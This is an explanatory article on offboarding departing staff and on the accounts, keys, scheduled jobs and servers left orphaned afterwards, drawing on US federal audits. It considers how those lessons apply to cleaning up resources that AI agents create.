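# Employee offboarding and orphaned cloud resources as precedents for cleaning up after AI agents

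## What is left behind when a person, a project or an AI agent is finished?

Offboarding is the procedure for ending a person's or system's role and access in an organisation. When an employee resigns, it includes closing the mail account, cancelling passwords, collecting the laptop and passing unfinished work to a colleague. The employee's password will still work after they leave unless somebody cancels it, and any server they started will keep running and costing money until somebody stops it.

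A leftover is any account, credential, job or resource that is still live after the person, project or task it served is gone. It is orphaned if no current person is responsible for it. An account or resource is dormant if nobody and nothing has used it for a set period, whether or not it has an owner. The account of someone on a year's parental leave is dormant but has an owner, while a backup job whose author left in 2019 may be orphaned and still run every night.

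Employers have dealt with what departing staff leave behind for as long as staff have had computer accounts. More recently, employers have begun to use AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks with little or no human direction at each step. Agents can also open accounts, start servers and schedule jobs, much faster than people can, so experience with departing staff may be a guide to cleaning up after agents.

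### What there is to remove

An account is a named record that lets a person or program use a computer system, such as a salesperson's entry in the company mail system. A credential is what the holder presents to prove their right to use the account, such as a password or a key (a long secret string that a program sends instead of a password). A permission is a rule about what the account may do, such as letting the salesperson read the customer database but not change it.

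Accounts and credentials that belong to software rather than people are called non-human identities. One kind is the service account, which a program or automated task runs under. A backup program, for example, might sign in to the database as "backup-service". A scheduled job, called a cron job on Unix systems, is a command that runs at fixed times without anyone present, such as one that copies the sales figures at two every morning. An instance is a virtual server rented from a cloud provider. A customer might rent one for a week to test a new version of a website.

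One person may have several accounts in the same system. A server administrator, for example, may have a privileged account for installing updates and a regular one for reading mail. Most of these accounts rely on a directory, a central list of users and their passwords that other systems check when someone signs in.

### Joiners, movers and leavers

Administrators divide a person's time with an organisation into three phases. Microsoft's *What are lifecycle workflows*, a guide to the company's software for automating them, defines a joiner as someone who comes to need access, such as a new employee. A mover crosses a boundary within the organisation, such as a marketer who joins the sales team. A leaver no longer needs access, for example because they have retired or been dismissed. Movers are easy to overlook because a marketer who joins the sales team is unlikely to complain about still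 having access to the marketing files, though they will complain if they can't open the sales files.

Removal begins with a signal called an end event. At U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the federal agency that handles immigration applications, this signal is a message from a supervisor, according to DHS OIG's *USCIS Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2022), an audit by the inspector general of the agency's parent department. The supervisor, who should hear of the departure two weeks ahead, notifies an exit clearance officer. For a contractor, the official who oversees the contract does this. The officer files a request in the agency's IT help system with the date on which access should end, and the service desk disables the account. Department policy calls for access to end immediately, and USCIS aims to end it within 24 hours. When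 someone moves between offices, the supervisor works with the receiving office to review the person's access and remove what the new job does not need.

The service desk can act only on departures that are reported, and the auditors found that managers did not always report them. Software can remove the need for a manager's report. The personnel department enters a leave date in its system, and a synchronising program copies the date into the directory. Microsoft's deployment guide lists Workday and SuccessFactors, two widely used personnel systems, among the possible sources. The date then triggers the next steps automatically. In Microsoft's standard templates, the software removes the employee from selected groups and chat teams seven days before the leave date. On the day, it disables the account and removes the remaining group and team memberships. A later step removes the software licences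 and deletes the account. For a sudden dismissal, an administrator manually starts a separate template that deletes the account at once.

Changes in the directory then have to reach other systems. Microsoft's provisioning service passes them on to connected applications, typically every 20 to 40 minutes. For applications that aren't connected, Microsoft advises employers to set up a manual process, such as a ticket that opens automatically for an administrator to remove the user. Finally, the departing employee hands in the laptop, keys and building pass.

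### What the official standard requires

The usual reference for this is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security measures, called controls, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The latest release, 5.2.0, dates from August 2025, and its list of changes does not include the controls on account management (AC-2) or personnel termination (PS-4).

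NIST's AC-2 control covers every type of account, including service accounts. An organisation must assign managers to its accounts and tell them when a user leaves or transfers, or when an account is no longer required. It must also review accounts at regular intervals. If a group shares a password, the organisation needs a process for changing it whenever someone leaves the group. An optional enhancement requires the organisation to disable any account that has expired, has been inactive for a set time, or is no longer associated with a user or individual.

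PS-4 covers the end of employment. The organisation must disable the leaver's access, revoke their credentials, hold an exit interview on security topics, retrieve property such as keys and hardware tokens, and retain access to the information and systems the leaver controlled. A related control, PS-5, requires a review of access when someone transfers, and PS-7 requires the employers of outside contractors to report departures.

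The controls leave a blank for each organisation to fill in its own deadline, and the 24-hour target at USCIS is one agency's definition of "immediately". The fifth duty in PS-4 is to keep things, which is sensible because colleagues may need the leaver's files and servers the next morning. But an organisation can comply fully with PS-4 and still have all the leaver's servers running, so someone has to decide separately which of them to keep.

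### Revocation, deprovisioning and teardown

People speak loosely of "removing access", and the phrase covers three different operations.

Revocation makes a credential or permission stop working, but it can take time to have full effect. When someone signs in through Microsoft's directory, many applications receive two digital passes: an access token, which opens the application for a short time, and a refresh token, which obtains the next access token when the first runs out. An administrator can cancel the refresh token immediately. But according to CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a playbook entry from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, nobody can revoke an access token for Microsoft 365, and it works until it expires, by default after an hour. Microsoft offers a feature that cuts this delay to near zero, but only for applications that support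 it. Many browser applications also issue their own session token, which the directory can't directly control, so only the application can end the session early.

Deprovisioning removes an identity along with its accounts, permissions and registrations. A disabled account still exists, so an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, can switch it back on. Deleting an identity from the directory does not guarantee that all its access is revoked, because some applications let users sign in directly with a separate password, which may still work after the deletion.

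Teardown stops and deletes a running resource such as a server. A server can keep running without its creator's account, so an organisation can revoke all of an engineer's credentials, delete the engineer's identity, and still be paying for the engineer's servers. A key can also outlast the server it was stored on. If an administrator deletes a server where a program kept a cloud key, the key remains valid, and any copy of it still gives the same access.

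### A departing engineer

Suppose a fairly typical engineer resigns after four years at a company with automated offboarding. The personnel department enters the leave date, and the software runs on that date. The engineer could leave twelve things behind.

| Item | Does the end event reach it? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Mail account | Yes | The software disables the sign-in and later deletes the account |
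| Cloud login that goes through the directory | Yes | No new sign-ins; an open session may last until its token expires |
| Laptop and building pass | Yes, through the exit procedure | The engineer hands them in |
| Account on an outside design website | Only through a ticket | An administrator must close it by hand |
| Personal access token, a key the engineer made for the code store | Only if the code store also closes the engineer's account or cancels the token | Otherwise any script that holds the token keeps working |
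| Automation in an office tool that forwards invoices | In part | It may stop when the engineer's sign-in lapses, but it stays in the tool |
| Nightly job that copies the sales database | No | It runs again that night |
| Service account under which the job runs | No | It stays valid |
| Cloud key in the job's script | No | It stays valid |
| Test server | No | It keeps running, and the bill keeps coming |
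| Web address that points at the test server | No | It keeps pointing there |
| Password that five colleagues share for a supplier's website | No | The engineer still knows it |

When a person leaves, cleanup reaches only the items linked to their record, and how dangerous or expensive an item is matters little. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lifecycle Event-Driven Provisioning*, a manual page for an identity-management product called IdentityIQ, describes the standard action for a leaver, in which the software creates and runs a plan to disable all the accounts that the leaving identity has. "All" here can only mean the accounts recorded in the software as the engineer's. The plan therefore misses the service account, which has its own name; the web address, which is listed in a different system; and the shared password, which the engineer remembers.

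An employer can make the end event cover more resources. Microsoft's software accepts custom tasks, and one of them could look for servers that carry the engineer's name. None of the standard tasks in its leaver templates does this, and a custom task would find the test server only if somebody had recorded its owner when the server started.

Deleting everything in the lower half of the table would be a mistake too. If the finance team relies on the nightly copy, the job needs a new owner, who should be found before the engineer leaves. The test server might be useless, or a colleague might have started using it last month. The engineer could probably say which in a minute, but an administrator who finds the server on the bill a year later may have no easy way to know.

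This is harder when a project ends, because the team moves to other work and no change in the personnel system triggers the process. NIST's requirement to give notice when accounts are "no longer required" formally covers this case, but someone has to notice that the need has ended.

### AI agents, as leftovers and as leavers

A person gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent then works in a loop. Its language model proposes an action, a surrounding program carries it out with a tool such as a command line, a browser or a cloud provider's controls, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. NIST (2026) uses a broader definition, "software systems that use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks", which would also cover a lot of older automation. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the newer systems by their ability to acquire credentials,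 build up context in memory systems and take irreversible actions at machine speed. They also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the work.

When an employee sets up an agent, say to answer suppliers' questions, and then leaves the company, the agent is orphaned: it keeps running under its own credentials without an owner. The personnel system does record the owner's leave date, which can trigger a handover. Microsoft sells a template that, on the owner's last day, transfers sponsorship of the agent, meaning responsibility for it, to the owner's manager and emails the manager and any co-sponsors. It leaves the manager to find out whether anyone still needs the agent.

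In the other situation, the agent itself finishes. Suppose the engineer, before resigning, had asked an agent to test a new version of the billing program. The agent rents an instance, creates a database and a key for it, schedules an hourly check, and reports that the task is complete. The engineer's table already includes every kind of thing the agent made. But the agent has no personnel record and no last day. The closest it has to an end event is completing the task, which may or may not trigger the removal of what it made. If sub-agents did some of the work, the things they created count as well.

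The meaning of "removing" an agent is also less clear. Otsuka and colleagues separate four kinds of identity: the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions, tools and credentials), the process running on a particular machine, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. These can end at different times. Stopping the process leaves the configuration in place, so the agent can be started again, and the delegated authority may remain valid.

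Standards for agents are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, opened a consultation on applying existing identity standards to agents. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of controls to AI. In October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. (An executive order had federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The publication plan in NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) puts the volume on agents last of five, with the whole series due to be final in 2027.

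Specialists disagree about how much past experience with identity management applies to agents. In a post drawing on comments on the concept paper, NIST described many of the problems with agents' access as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". Otsuka and colleagues argue that extending identity systems built for people will not work, and that agents need systems designed from first principles. They point out that an agent has no body to identify, has no memory from one session to the next by default, and can run as thousands of copies of the same configuration at once.

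Their argument is about identity in general, and cleaning up is a narrower problem. A forgotten server costs the same whoever started it. The lack of memory does matter, though, because a departing engineer can spend the last week writing down what is running and where, while an agent that keeps no memory can do this only if something recorded its actions as it worked. So it remains to be seen whether a company that loses track of an engineer's test server will lose track of an agent's for the same reasons, and whether what helped with departing staff and finished projects would also help with agents.

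## How often does a departing person keep their access?

The best public evidence comes from inspectors general, the independent auditors attached to US government departments, because they publish much of what they find. They usually take a list of people who have left, check when each person's account stopped working, and count the accounts that stayed active past the deadline. Since 2022 they have published results for four agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The share of accounts that missed the deadline varied from about one in five to five in six, partly because the auditors did not always use the same deadline.

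### Missing notices at the immigration agency

The USCIS audit is the most useful of the four because the auditors traced the late removals to a cause. The agency's own target was to remove access within 24 hours. In a statistical sample of 297 people who left in fiscal year 2021, DHS OIG found that 98 (33 percent) still had network access after that time, and 48 of them kept it for at least 22 days.

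For 83 of the 98 late accounts, the service desk had received no notice of the departure, or a late or incorrect one. A slow desk could explain at most the other 15, and the auditors found that the desk generally acted on time when it got a proper notice. The weak point was the reporting of departures, because nothing stopped working if a supervisor forgot to do it. Personnel officials told the auditors that they had no adequate way to identify managers who failed to report departures, and nobody had updated the exit procedure since 2013.

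Instead of timely notices, USCIS relied on a timer that disabled any account after 30 days of inactivity. Such a timer counts from the account's last use, regardless of when its owner left. Someone who last signs in on their final afternoon keeps access for another month, and each later sign-in from home restarts the count. The timer therefore works best on people who have forgotten about their accounts, and they are also the least likely to misuse them.

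USCIS already had much of the information it needed. Its personnel office kept reports of people who had left or moved. In response to the audit, the agency began work on comparing these reports with exit requests, so that it could email supervisors whose requests were missing. It had not used the reports this way before, even for movers, whom it listed every two weeks. In fiscal year 2021, 864 people changed offices within USCIS without a formal check that their access suited the new job, though some may have had the right access anyway. An internal review had identified this gap in May 2017. The agency planned to close it by May 2022 but had not done so by August 2022.

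A yearly review of accounts should catch some of the departures and moves that supervisors fail to report. USCIS required one for administrators' privileged accounts, but the auditors found 599 people with such accounts whose access nobody had reviewed in the past year. Of those, 143 had either never had a formal review or had their last one at least nine years earlier. The software that prompted supervisors to review ordinary accounts could not handle privileged ones, and USCIS had not set up another way to review them.

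### Three more agencies in the same department

At Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), 159 of 190 people who left still had access after their last day, according to Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE's access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds*. ICE also depended on supervisors to request removal. As a fallback, a script disabled accounts after more than 45 days without a sign-in, yet 25 of those people still had access 45 days or more after they left. Either the script missed their accounts, or someone had signed in after the departure and restarted the count, which would be more worrying.

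The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a better tool. Since 2019, it had required supervisors to use a system that could schedule the removal of a leaver's access for their last workday. But 75 percent of the leavers' accounts that auditors examined were still active after that day, mostly because supervisors had not scheduled the removal, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2023). HSToday, a news site on homeland security, reported that 214 of the 263 late accounts closed only when a backup control took effect. Such controls included disabling an account when the person's pay status changed in the payroll database or when their identity card became inactive. FEMA did record these departures, but the records that triggered the closures were kept for other purposes and updated later.

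The most recent audit covers Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and ran from October 2024 to December 2025. Jamison (2026), in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control*, reported that CBP had failed to promptly disable 20 percent of the sampled employee accounts and 15 percent of the contractor accounts that the auditors identified. According to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*, the agency blamed several factors, including human error and difficulty tracking changes to access over time. Even an ordinary leftover account could have been used to do great damage, because all of the more than 76,000 network users had access to a highly privileged service account that let them change other people's passwords and take over accounts with access to sensitive data. CBP has since revoked the excess privileges.

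These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the agencies, because an account closed the morning after a leaver's last day counts as late at ICE and FEMA but on time at USCIS. Long delays are easier to compare because a one-day difference hardly affects them. About one leaver in six at USCIS kept access for at least 22 days, and about one in eight at ICE kept it for at least 45 days. A backlog at the service desk is unlikely to explain delays this long.

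The agencies did no better at removing access from movers. FEMA could not show that it had removed unneeded access for any of the 2,797 people who changed offices between October 2020 and January 2022, and ICE had no process for tracking what access a mover should lose. Only the CBP auditors measured how many movers had too much access, and they put the share at 17 percent. A later summary report by the DHS Office of Inspector General described similar deficiencies at USCIS, FEMA and ICE.

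### Cards, keys and unreliable records

Federal employees carry a personal identity verification card, a badge with a chip that opens doors and helps them sign in to computers. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) aims to revoke the card within 18 hours when someone leaves. FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors* covers 137,375 cardholders who left between fiscal years 2018 and 2021. The department revoked 51 percent of their cards on time and 22 percent late, and it may never have revoked the other 27 percent.

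The auditors could not be sure about the last group because the records were incomplete. Some officials said they had deliberately left the revocation date blank after revoking a card, because entering the dates made the system's reports so large that the system slowed down, according to The Intercept's *Department of Homeland Security Can't Even Secure Its Buildings*. The 27 percent therefore includes an unknown number of cards that no longer worked. DHS disputed the scale of the problem and told the auditors that it had deactivated the electronic keys in the cards, so people who had left could not use them to get into computer systems.

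As at USCIS, the auditors said some revocations were late because the department had no adequate way to ensure that managers told security officials about departures. The first recommendation in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Did Not Always Promptly Revoke PIV Card Access* is to set a specific deadline for managers to report departures. The official record lists all six recommendations as open.

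The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, made a more dangerous kind of error by listing former employees' access cards as recovered when they were still in use. *Access to Government Facilities and Computers Is Not Always Removed* (2016), a report by the agency's auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, compares the IRS's exit records with the door logs at its headquarters. Four cards listed as recovered had opened doors there between three days and more than five months after their holders left.

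The exit software had no list of what the IRS had issued to each person, so managers had to fill it in from memory or guesswork. In a sample of 200 former employees, 87 managers told the auditors that their employee had held a key to a secure office or workspace, but the software listed a key for only one of the 200. For 65 of the 200, the software recorded the return of an official credential that the IRS had never issued to them, according to its own inventory. Managers also said that 35 of the former employees had known the combination to a door lock, but the IRS could show that it had changed the combination in only five of those cases.

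Other departments had similar trouble with cards. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2021) tested the records of 2,703 people who had left the Department of Energy or its contractors. The department had not updated its card database for 39 percent of them, according to FEDweek, a newsletter for federal employees. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2023) found that contractors' cards at the Department of Transportation often stayed active because the department had not made clear who was accountable for collecting and deactivating them.

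Prompt notice does not always lead to prompt removal of access. *Access to Facilities and Sensitive Taxpayer Information Was Not Always Revoked* (2020), a follow-up audit of the IRS by the Treasury's auditors, found that 13 percent of 9,469 exit records were dated more than a week after the departure, in some cases for valid reasons. But even when managers filed the paperwork on time, the security office failed to remove building access within the required 18 hours for 79 percent of a random sample of people who had left. During the audit, the office changed its deadline to three business days.

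That finding is about door access and the one at USCIS is about network accounts, so both can be right. Together they suggest that an organisation needs to measure the time from departure to notice separately from the time from notice to removal, because a single figure for late accounts doesn't show which delay to fix.

### When the work ends before the job does

In 2025 thousands of IRS employees accepted an offer to resign later and went on administrative leave until then, still employed but with no work to do. Auditors found that in June 2025 about 17,000 of the nearly 21,500 people on this leave could still get into the IRS network, and more than 14,000 could still use at least one sensitive system. The auditors saw no legitimate business reason for this access. At first the IRS also had no policy of collecting or disabling the identity cards of people on leave.

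This failure differs from the one at USCIS, where people left and nobody told the service desk. The IRS removed access when employment formally ended, which for these 17,000 employees was months after they stopped working. They would have kept their access until then even if every manager had followed the exit procedure perfectly.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, had the same problem on a smaller scale. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Timely Access Removal* (2019) examines people who stopped working before their last official day, often to use up leave before retiring. It identifies 153 such people among the 723 who left in 2018. The auditors allowed seven days from the last day worked for access to be removed, a limit they took from security rules for the electricity grid. Sixty-eight of the 153 kept access to buildings, computers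 or both for longer than that, including 20 who kept it for more than 90 days. TVA had discharged six of the 68, two of whom kept access for more than 90 days.

TVA could remove access automatically when its personnel system showed that a person was no longer actively employed, but its policies gave supervisors no guidance about people who stopped working before then. Automatic offboarding like Microsoft's would have the same gap if it received only the last day of employment. To close the gap, somebody has to record the last day of work separately from the last day of employment, or request removal by hand.

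Contractors pose a related difficulty because their work ends with a contract and another company employs them. In *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024), the Treasury's auditors checked 18,454 contractor staff whom the IRS listed as active in April 2023 and found that 1,821, about 10 percent, no longer had an ongoing contract. As of October, they found only 15 of the 1,821 who could still get into the IRS network, including 12 with access to systems that held sensitive data. They could not check another 299 because the IRS could not supply the necessary identification numbers. The number of outdated personnel records is therefore a poor measure of how many people can still sign in, though such records make those people harder to find.

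Correcting the records also took time. The IRS told the auditors in September 2023 that it was cleaning up the list. In January 2024, the auditors checked a random sample of 72 of the former contractors and found that the IRS had marked only 37 as having left.

### A recurring finding

In 2008 almost 800 former employees and contractors of FEMA still had active accounts, according to Nextgov's *Audit shows continued weaknesses in FEMA's IT security* (2008). FEMA responded by developing a twice-yearly check of who needed access and by dropping leavers' locked accounts after 45 days instead of 90. The next year's audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Information Technology Management Letter for the Federal Emergency Management Agency Component* (2009), again found that FEMA did not disable leavers' accounts promptly. Of the audit's 26 findings, which covered all aspects of computer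 security, 15 wholly or partly repeated findings from the year before.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Former Employees Had Access to Internal Revenue Service Credit Cards and Computers* (2000) followed up on a 1998 audit. Auditors reviewed 568 former employees in four IRS districts, 379 of whom had held computer passwords. The IRS had cancelled 48 percent of the passwords late. It took eight days on average to cancel a password and 45 days to cancel a government travel card.

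Between the two audits, the IRS tried to match a list of former employees against a list of cardholders by computer, but the match failed because the lists recorded names inconsistently. It also piloted a new exit procedure at two sites. The new handbook gave managers up to two days after an employee left to start cancelling computer access. The IRS evaluated the pilot by surveying participants about their impressions of the guidelines and training, but did not measure how long former employees kept their access.

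| Agency and year of audit | Whom the auditors examined | What should have ended the access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA, 2008 | Former staff and contractors | Departure | Almost 800 accounts still active |
| FEMA, 2023 | A sample of leavers | Last workday | 75 percent of accounts active after that day |
| IRS, 2000 | 379 leavers with computer passwords | Departure | 48 percent of passwords cancelled late |
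| IRS, 2016 | More than 4,100 leavers, estimated from a sample of 200 | Departure | Return of all security items unverifiable for 66 percent |
| IRS, 2024 | 18,454 contractor staff listed as active | End of the contract | 1,821 without an ongoing contract, 15 of them with network access |
| IRS, 2026 | Nearly 21,500 employees on leave | End of active work | About 17,000 with network access |

The table shows that auditors kept finding people with access they should have lost, long after the agencies had agreed to fix the problem. It can't show whether either agency improved, because the auditors measured something different each time. Similarly, the audit that found the blank revocation dates was the fourth since 2007 to report that DHS was failing to deactivate identity cards.

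There is much less evidence that leavers used their access. Apart from the four cards at IRS headquarters, the 2000 audit found that two former employees might have made 18 inappropriate calls between them with government telephone cards. In August 2026 the Treasury's auditors reported on equipment assigned to about 22,000 people who had left the IRS in the spring and summer of 2025. The agency still could not account for 594 devices, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, but it gave the auditors evidence that the former employees had not used its network after leaving. Most people who keep access after leaving a job probably never try it, and many may not know they have it.

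### How far the figures apply

These are all US government bodies, and their auditors often looked where they already expected problems, so the rates may be higher than in a typical government office. The TVA audit began with a concern about people who stop work early, and several of the IRS audits followed up on bad results. The rates also can't be averaged, because the deadline for removing access ranges from the last workday at FEMA to a week later at TVA, and the samples differ. Some cover everyone who left, while others cover only people with a password or only people who had stopped work early.

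The figures may also be too low. The USCIS account tests and most of the IRS ones looked at access to each agency's own network, which an exit procedure should be able to remove most easily. They did not count leftover accounts on outside websites. At CBP, the system for managing access did not even cover all of the agency's own applications.

The audits don't show how private companies or governments elsewhere compare. A company may have better software and fewer layers of management than a federal department, but it may also use more outside services, each with its own accounts to close. Companies have no inspector general to publish such audits.

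## What happens to scheduled jobs, service accounts and keys when their creator leaves?

Personnel records include the date a person leaves, even if nobody acts on it, but there is no such date for the automation that person built. What happens to the automation depends mostly on whose account it runs under.

Suppose a nightly job that copies the sales database runs under a departing engineer's own account. When the company disables that account, the copying stops, and on Monday the finance team finds that its figures are three days old. An administrator in a hurry may re-enable the account, which restores the job and possibly the engineer's access. If the job runs under a service account instead, it continues after the engineer leaves, whether or not finance still wants the copy, and nobody maintains the account's password or permissions.

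Employers soon notice when a scheduled job stops, because someone who needs it complains within days, but nobody complains about a job that keeps running after its purpose has gone. Each outage therefore gives administrators a reason to move more automation to service accounts, which means the jobs are no longer tied to a person whose departure the company would record.

According to the help pages of one service for automated software builds, each schedule runs in the name of a user and fails if that user leaves the customer's organisation. It can also fail if the user loses permission to read the credentials the build needs, so a change of role can break a schedule too. The pages suggest reassigning the schedule to an active user or to the scheduling system itself, and recommend a machine account so that the schedule doesn't depend on any one team member. This is good advice for avoiding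 outages, but someone still has to remember to switch the schedule off when the project ends.

### What common platforms do

On Linux, locking a leaver's password stops them from signing in with it, but their cron jobs keep running and a login key may still work. Deleting the account normally stops the jobs. Some deletion commands leave the user's list of jobs on the disk, but the usual versions of cron skip a list whose owner no longer exists and write a line in the system log. Jobs that the leaver added to the system-wide list, to run under the administrator's account or a service account, keep running in either case.

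The leaver's files often remain after the account is deleted. The standard command keeps the home directory unless the administrator asks to remove it, and it does not search the rest of the machine for other files. Linux records a file's owner as a number, so the remaining files belong to a number that no longer matches an account. If a new employee's account later gets that number, the new employee owns the files. This can easily happen when the deleted account was the newest, because Linux usually picks the next number above the highest in use.

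Windows can run a scheduled task while nobody is signed in because it stores the password of the account the task runs under. Once the company disables that account or changes its password, the task stays scheduled but fails to sign in each time it is due to run. Windows records the error in the task's history but doesn't alert anyone by default.

GitHub, a widely used host for program code, calls its automated tasks workflows. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, they can run at fixed times or in response to events such as a change to the code. If a company controls its staff's GitHub accounts from its own directory, a scheduled workflow stops once the directory has removed the last person associated with it. But GitHub has also documented that the workflow keeps running in that person's name if the company only removes them from one of its groups of projects and leaves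 the account open.

GitHub sends notices about a scheduled workflow to the person who created it or last changed its schedule, according to GitHub's *Notifications for workflow runs*. If that person has left, the warning that a job has failed may go to a mailbox nobody reads. GitHub's *Disable and enable workflows* explains that scheduled workflows in public projects are also switched off automatically after 60 days without activity in the project. This rule can stop a useful job whose project has needed no changes, and it does not cover the private projects where companies keep most of their internal code.

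Office automation tends to fail only partly when its creator leaves. In Microsoft's Power Automate, an employee can build a flow such as one that saves every emailed invoice to a shared folder. The flow reaches the mailbox and the folder through connections, each of which usually holds one person's sign-in. When the employee leaves, the flow stays in the system, but the steps that use their connections begin to fail. Any steps that use a colleague's connection can still work.

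Other tools keep running scheduled jobs after their creator leaves. A user of GoodData, a business reporting platform, asked on its community forum what happens to a scheduled email when the company removes the person who set it up, and was told that the other recipients still get it. This is convenient for colleagues, but a supplier whose contract has ended would also keep getting the email if they were on the list.

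| Automation | After the creator's account closes | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Linux cron job, password locked | Survives | Nobody |
| Linux cron job, account deleted | Stops, with at most a line in the log | Whoever relied on the result |
| Windows task with a stored password | Fails silently at each scheduled time | Whoever relied on the result |
| GitHub workflow, account managed by the company | Stops | Whoever relied on the result |
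| Power Automate flow | Survives, but some steps fail | Whoever relied on those steps |
| GoodData scheduled email | Survives | Nobody, because the email still arrives |
| Any job under a service account | Survives | Nobody |

Relying on users to notice when a job stops working is fine for a sales report that people read every morning, but it works badly for backups, which a company may not look at until it needs them.

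### Service accounts in the federal audits

The audits that counted former employees' accounts also looked at service accounts, with the most detailed results for USCIS. The agency was supposed to review every service account and change its password each year, limit access to staff who needed it, and prevent people from signing in to it by hand. DHS OIG found that USCIS had broken all four rules.

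Of the 112 service accounts the auditors checked for reviews, 84 had not been reviewed for more than a year, including eight that had not been reviewed for more than five years. The review software could not handle service accounts or privileged accounts. The auditors also found 653 service accounts with passwords more than a year old, including 338 with passwords more than five years old. In addition, 61 users could reset the password of one highly privileged service account, though they had no need to. They had inherited the permission by mistake, and USCIS said it had not known they had it.

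Anyone who had learned one of those 338 passwords in the past five years, including people who had since left the agency, still knew a working password. The auditors also identified 738 service accounts that people could sign in to by hand, and noted that it is hard to tell who is using an account this way. Disabling a departing administrator's own account on their last day would not have kept them out if they knew such a password and could still reach the network.

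These figures don't show how many of the accounts were orphaned. A service account that nobody has reviewed for six years may run an essential program and have an attentive owner, or it may serve a system that USCIS switched off long ago. The agency was supposed to use the yearly review to find out which accounts were still needed and had an owner.

The powerful service account open to more than 76,000 users at CBP dated from 2019, according to Bureaucracy Times' *CBP's 7-Year Security Blind Spot* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit at length. CBP told the auditors that the monitoring it had added in recent years was less effective for older accounts. The auditors discovered the flaw during tests that included trying to break into the network. They also found more than 100 ways users could raise their own permissions to administrator level. Jamison reported that the gaps in CBP's access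 management system also limited what the agency could see of its service accounts.

There is no evidence that the CBP account was orphaned, and it may have been in daily use. But orphaned accounts are usually old, because it takes time for a creator to leave and for colleagues to forget the account exists. Monitoring that works best on new accounts is therefore weakest on the accounts most likely to be orphaned.

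Other parts of the department had similar weaknesses. HSToday's *DHS Components that did not Consistently Restrict Access to Systems and Information* covers an inspector general's summary that found inadequate control of service accounts at USCIS, FEMA and ICE. In autumn 2026, auditors reported that a fifth agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, had not secured its privileged accounts or carried out yearly access reviews. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds* that the auditors blamed inadequate policies and shortages of staff, resources and time. TSA has since introduced a monthly review.

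### Login keys for servers

Many automated jobs sign in to other machines with a Secure Shell (SSH) key. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote server and run commands on it. The person or program logging in keeps the private half of the key, and an administrator adds the public half to a list on the server, under the account it should open. The server then admits anyone who holds the private half.

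A person can protect a private key with a passphrase, but an automated job usually can't, because nobody is there to type it when the job runs. The key is therefore stored in an ordinary file that anyone with access to the machine can copy. The public key may also be stored under a shared or service account, in which case deleting the creator's account doesn't remove it.

The best-known official account of the problem is a 2015 NIST report by Ylonen, Turner and colleagues, *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*. It describes some large enterprises as having hundreds of thousands or even millions of SSH keys for automated access. Many organisations did not know how many keys they had or who held copies, and many had thousands that nobody tracked. The report suggests that many unused keys probably belonged to people who had left.

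These figures are rough, and the report gives no counting method. Two of its four authors worked for SSH Communications Security and Venafi, companies that sold products for managing keys, so they had unusual experience of the problem and a reason to emphasise it. The figures are useful as history, but they can't show how many keys a typical company has today or what share of them are leftovers.

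The report's explanation of why keys are hard to track is less dated. Ylonen and colleagues considered a complete inventory of private keys generally infeasible, because a key is so small that someone could print it and type it in later. An employer therefore can't be sure of recovering every copy from a departing engineer, but it can make all the copies useless by removing the public half from every server, provided it knows which servers to check. The report also recommends replacing the keys of automated jobs whenever an administrator who managed them leaves or changes role, which at a large company could mean thousands of changes after one resignation.

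An administrator can find unused keys in the logs, but it is harder to tell which keys are no longer needed. Some are used only in emergencies, such as the recovery of a failed data centre, so the report advises watching the logs for six to twelve months before removing any. LinuxSecurity notes that the SSH program cannot distinguish an orphaned key from an administrator's current key.

### How long a leaked key keeps working

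GitGuardian searches code for secrets (passwords, keys and similar credentials that programs use) and sells software for finding them. The company benefits if customers believe that secrets in code are a large and persistent problem, but it has made one of the few repeated measurements of how long these credentials last.

In 2022 GitGuardian collected secrets that people had exposed in public code on GitHub and tried them to confirm which ones worked. The company has since retested the same set. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025, and just over 64 percent in January 2026, more than three years after they were exposed.

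Comparing the two tests shows that fewer than one in ten of the secrets that still worked at the start of 2025 stopped working during the year. At that rate, it would take almost eight years for half of the remaining secrets to stop working.

More recent leaks follow a similar pattern. GitGuardian found that 77 percent of the valid secrets it had detected in 2025 still worked, compared with 70 percent of those from 2024 and 66 percent of those from 2023. If the groups are otherwise alike, most owners who cancel a leaked secret do so within the first year, and secrets that still work after that are rarely cancelled.

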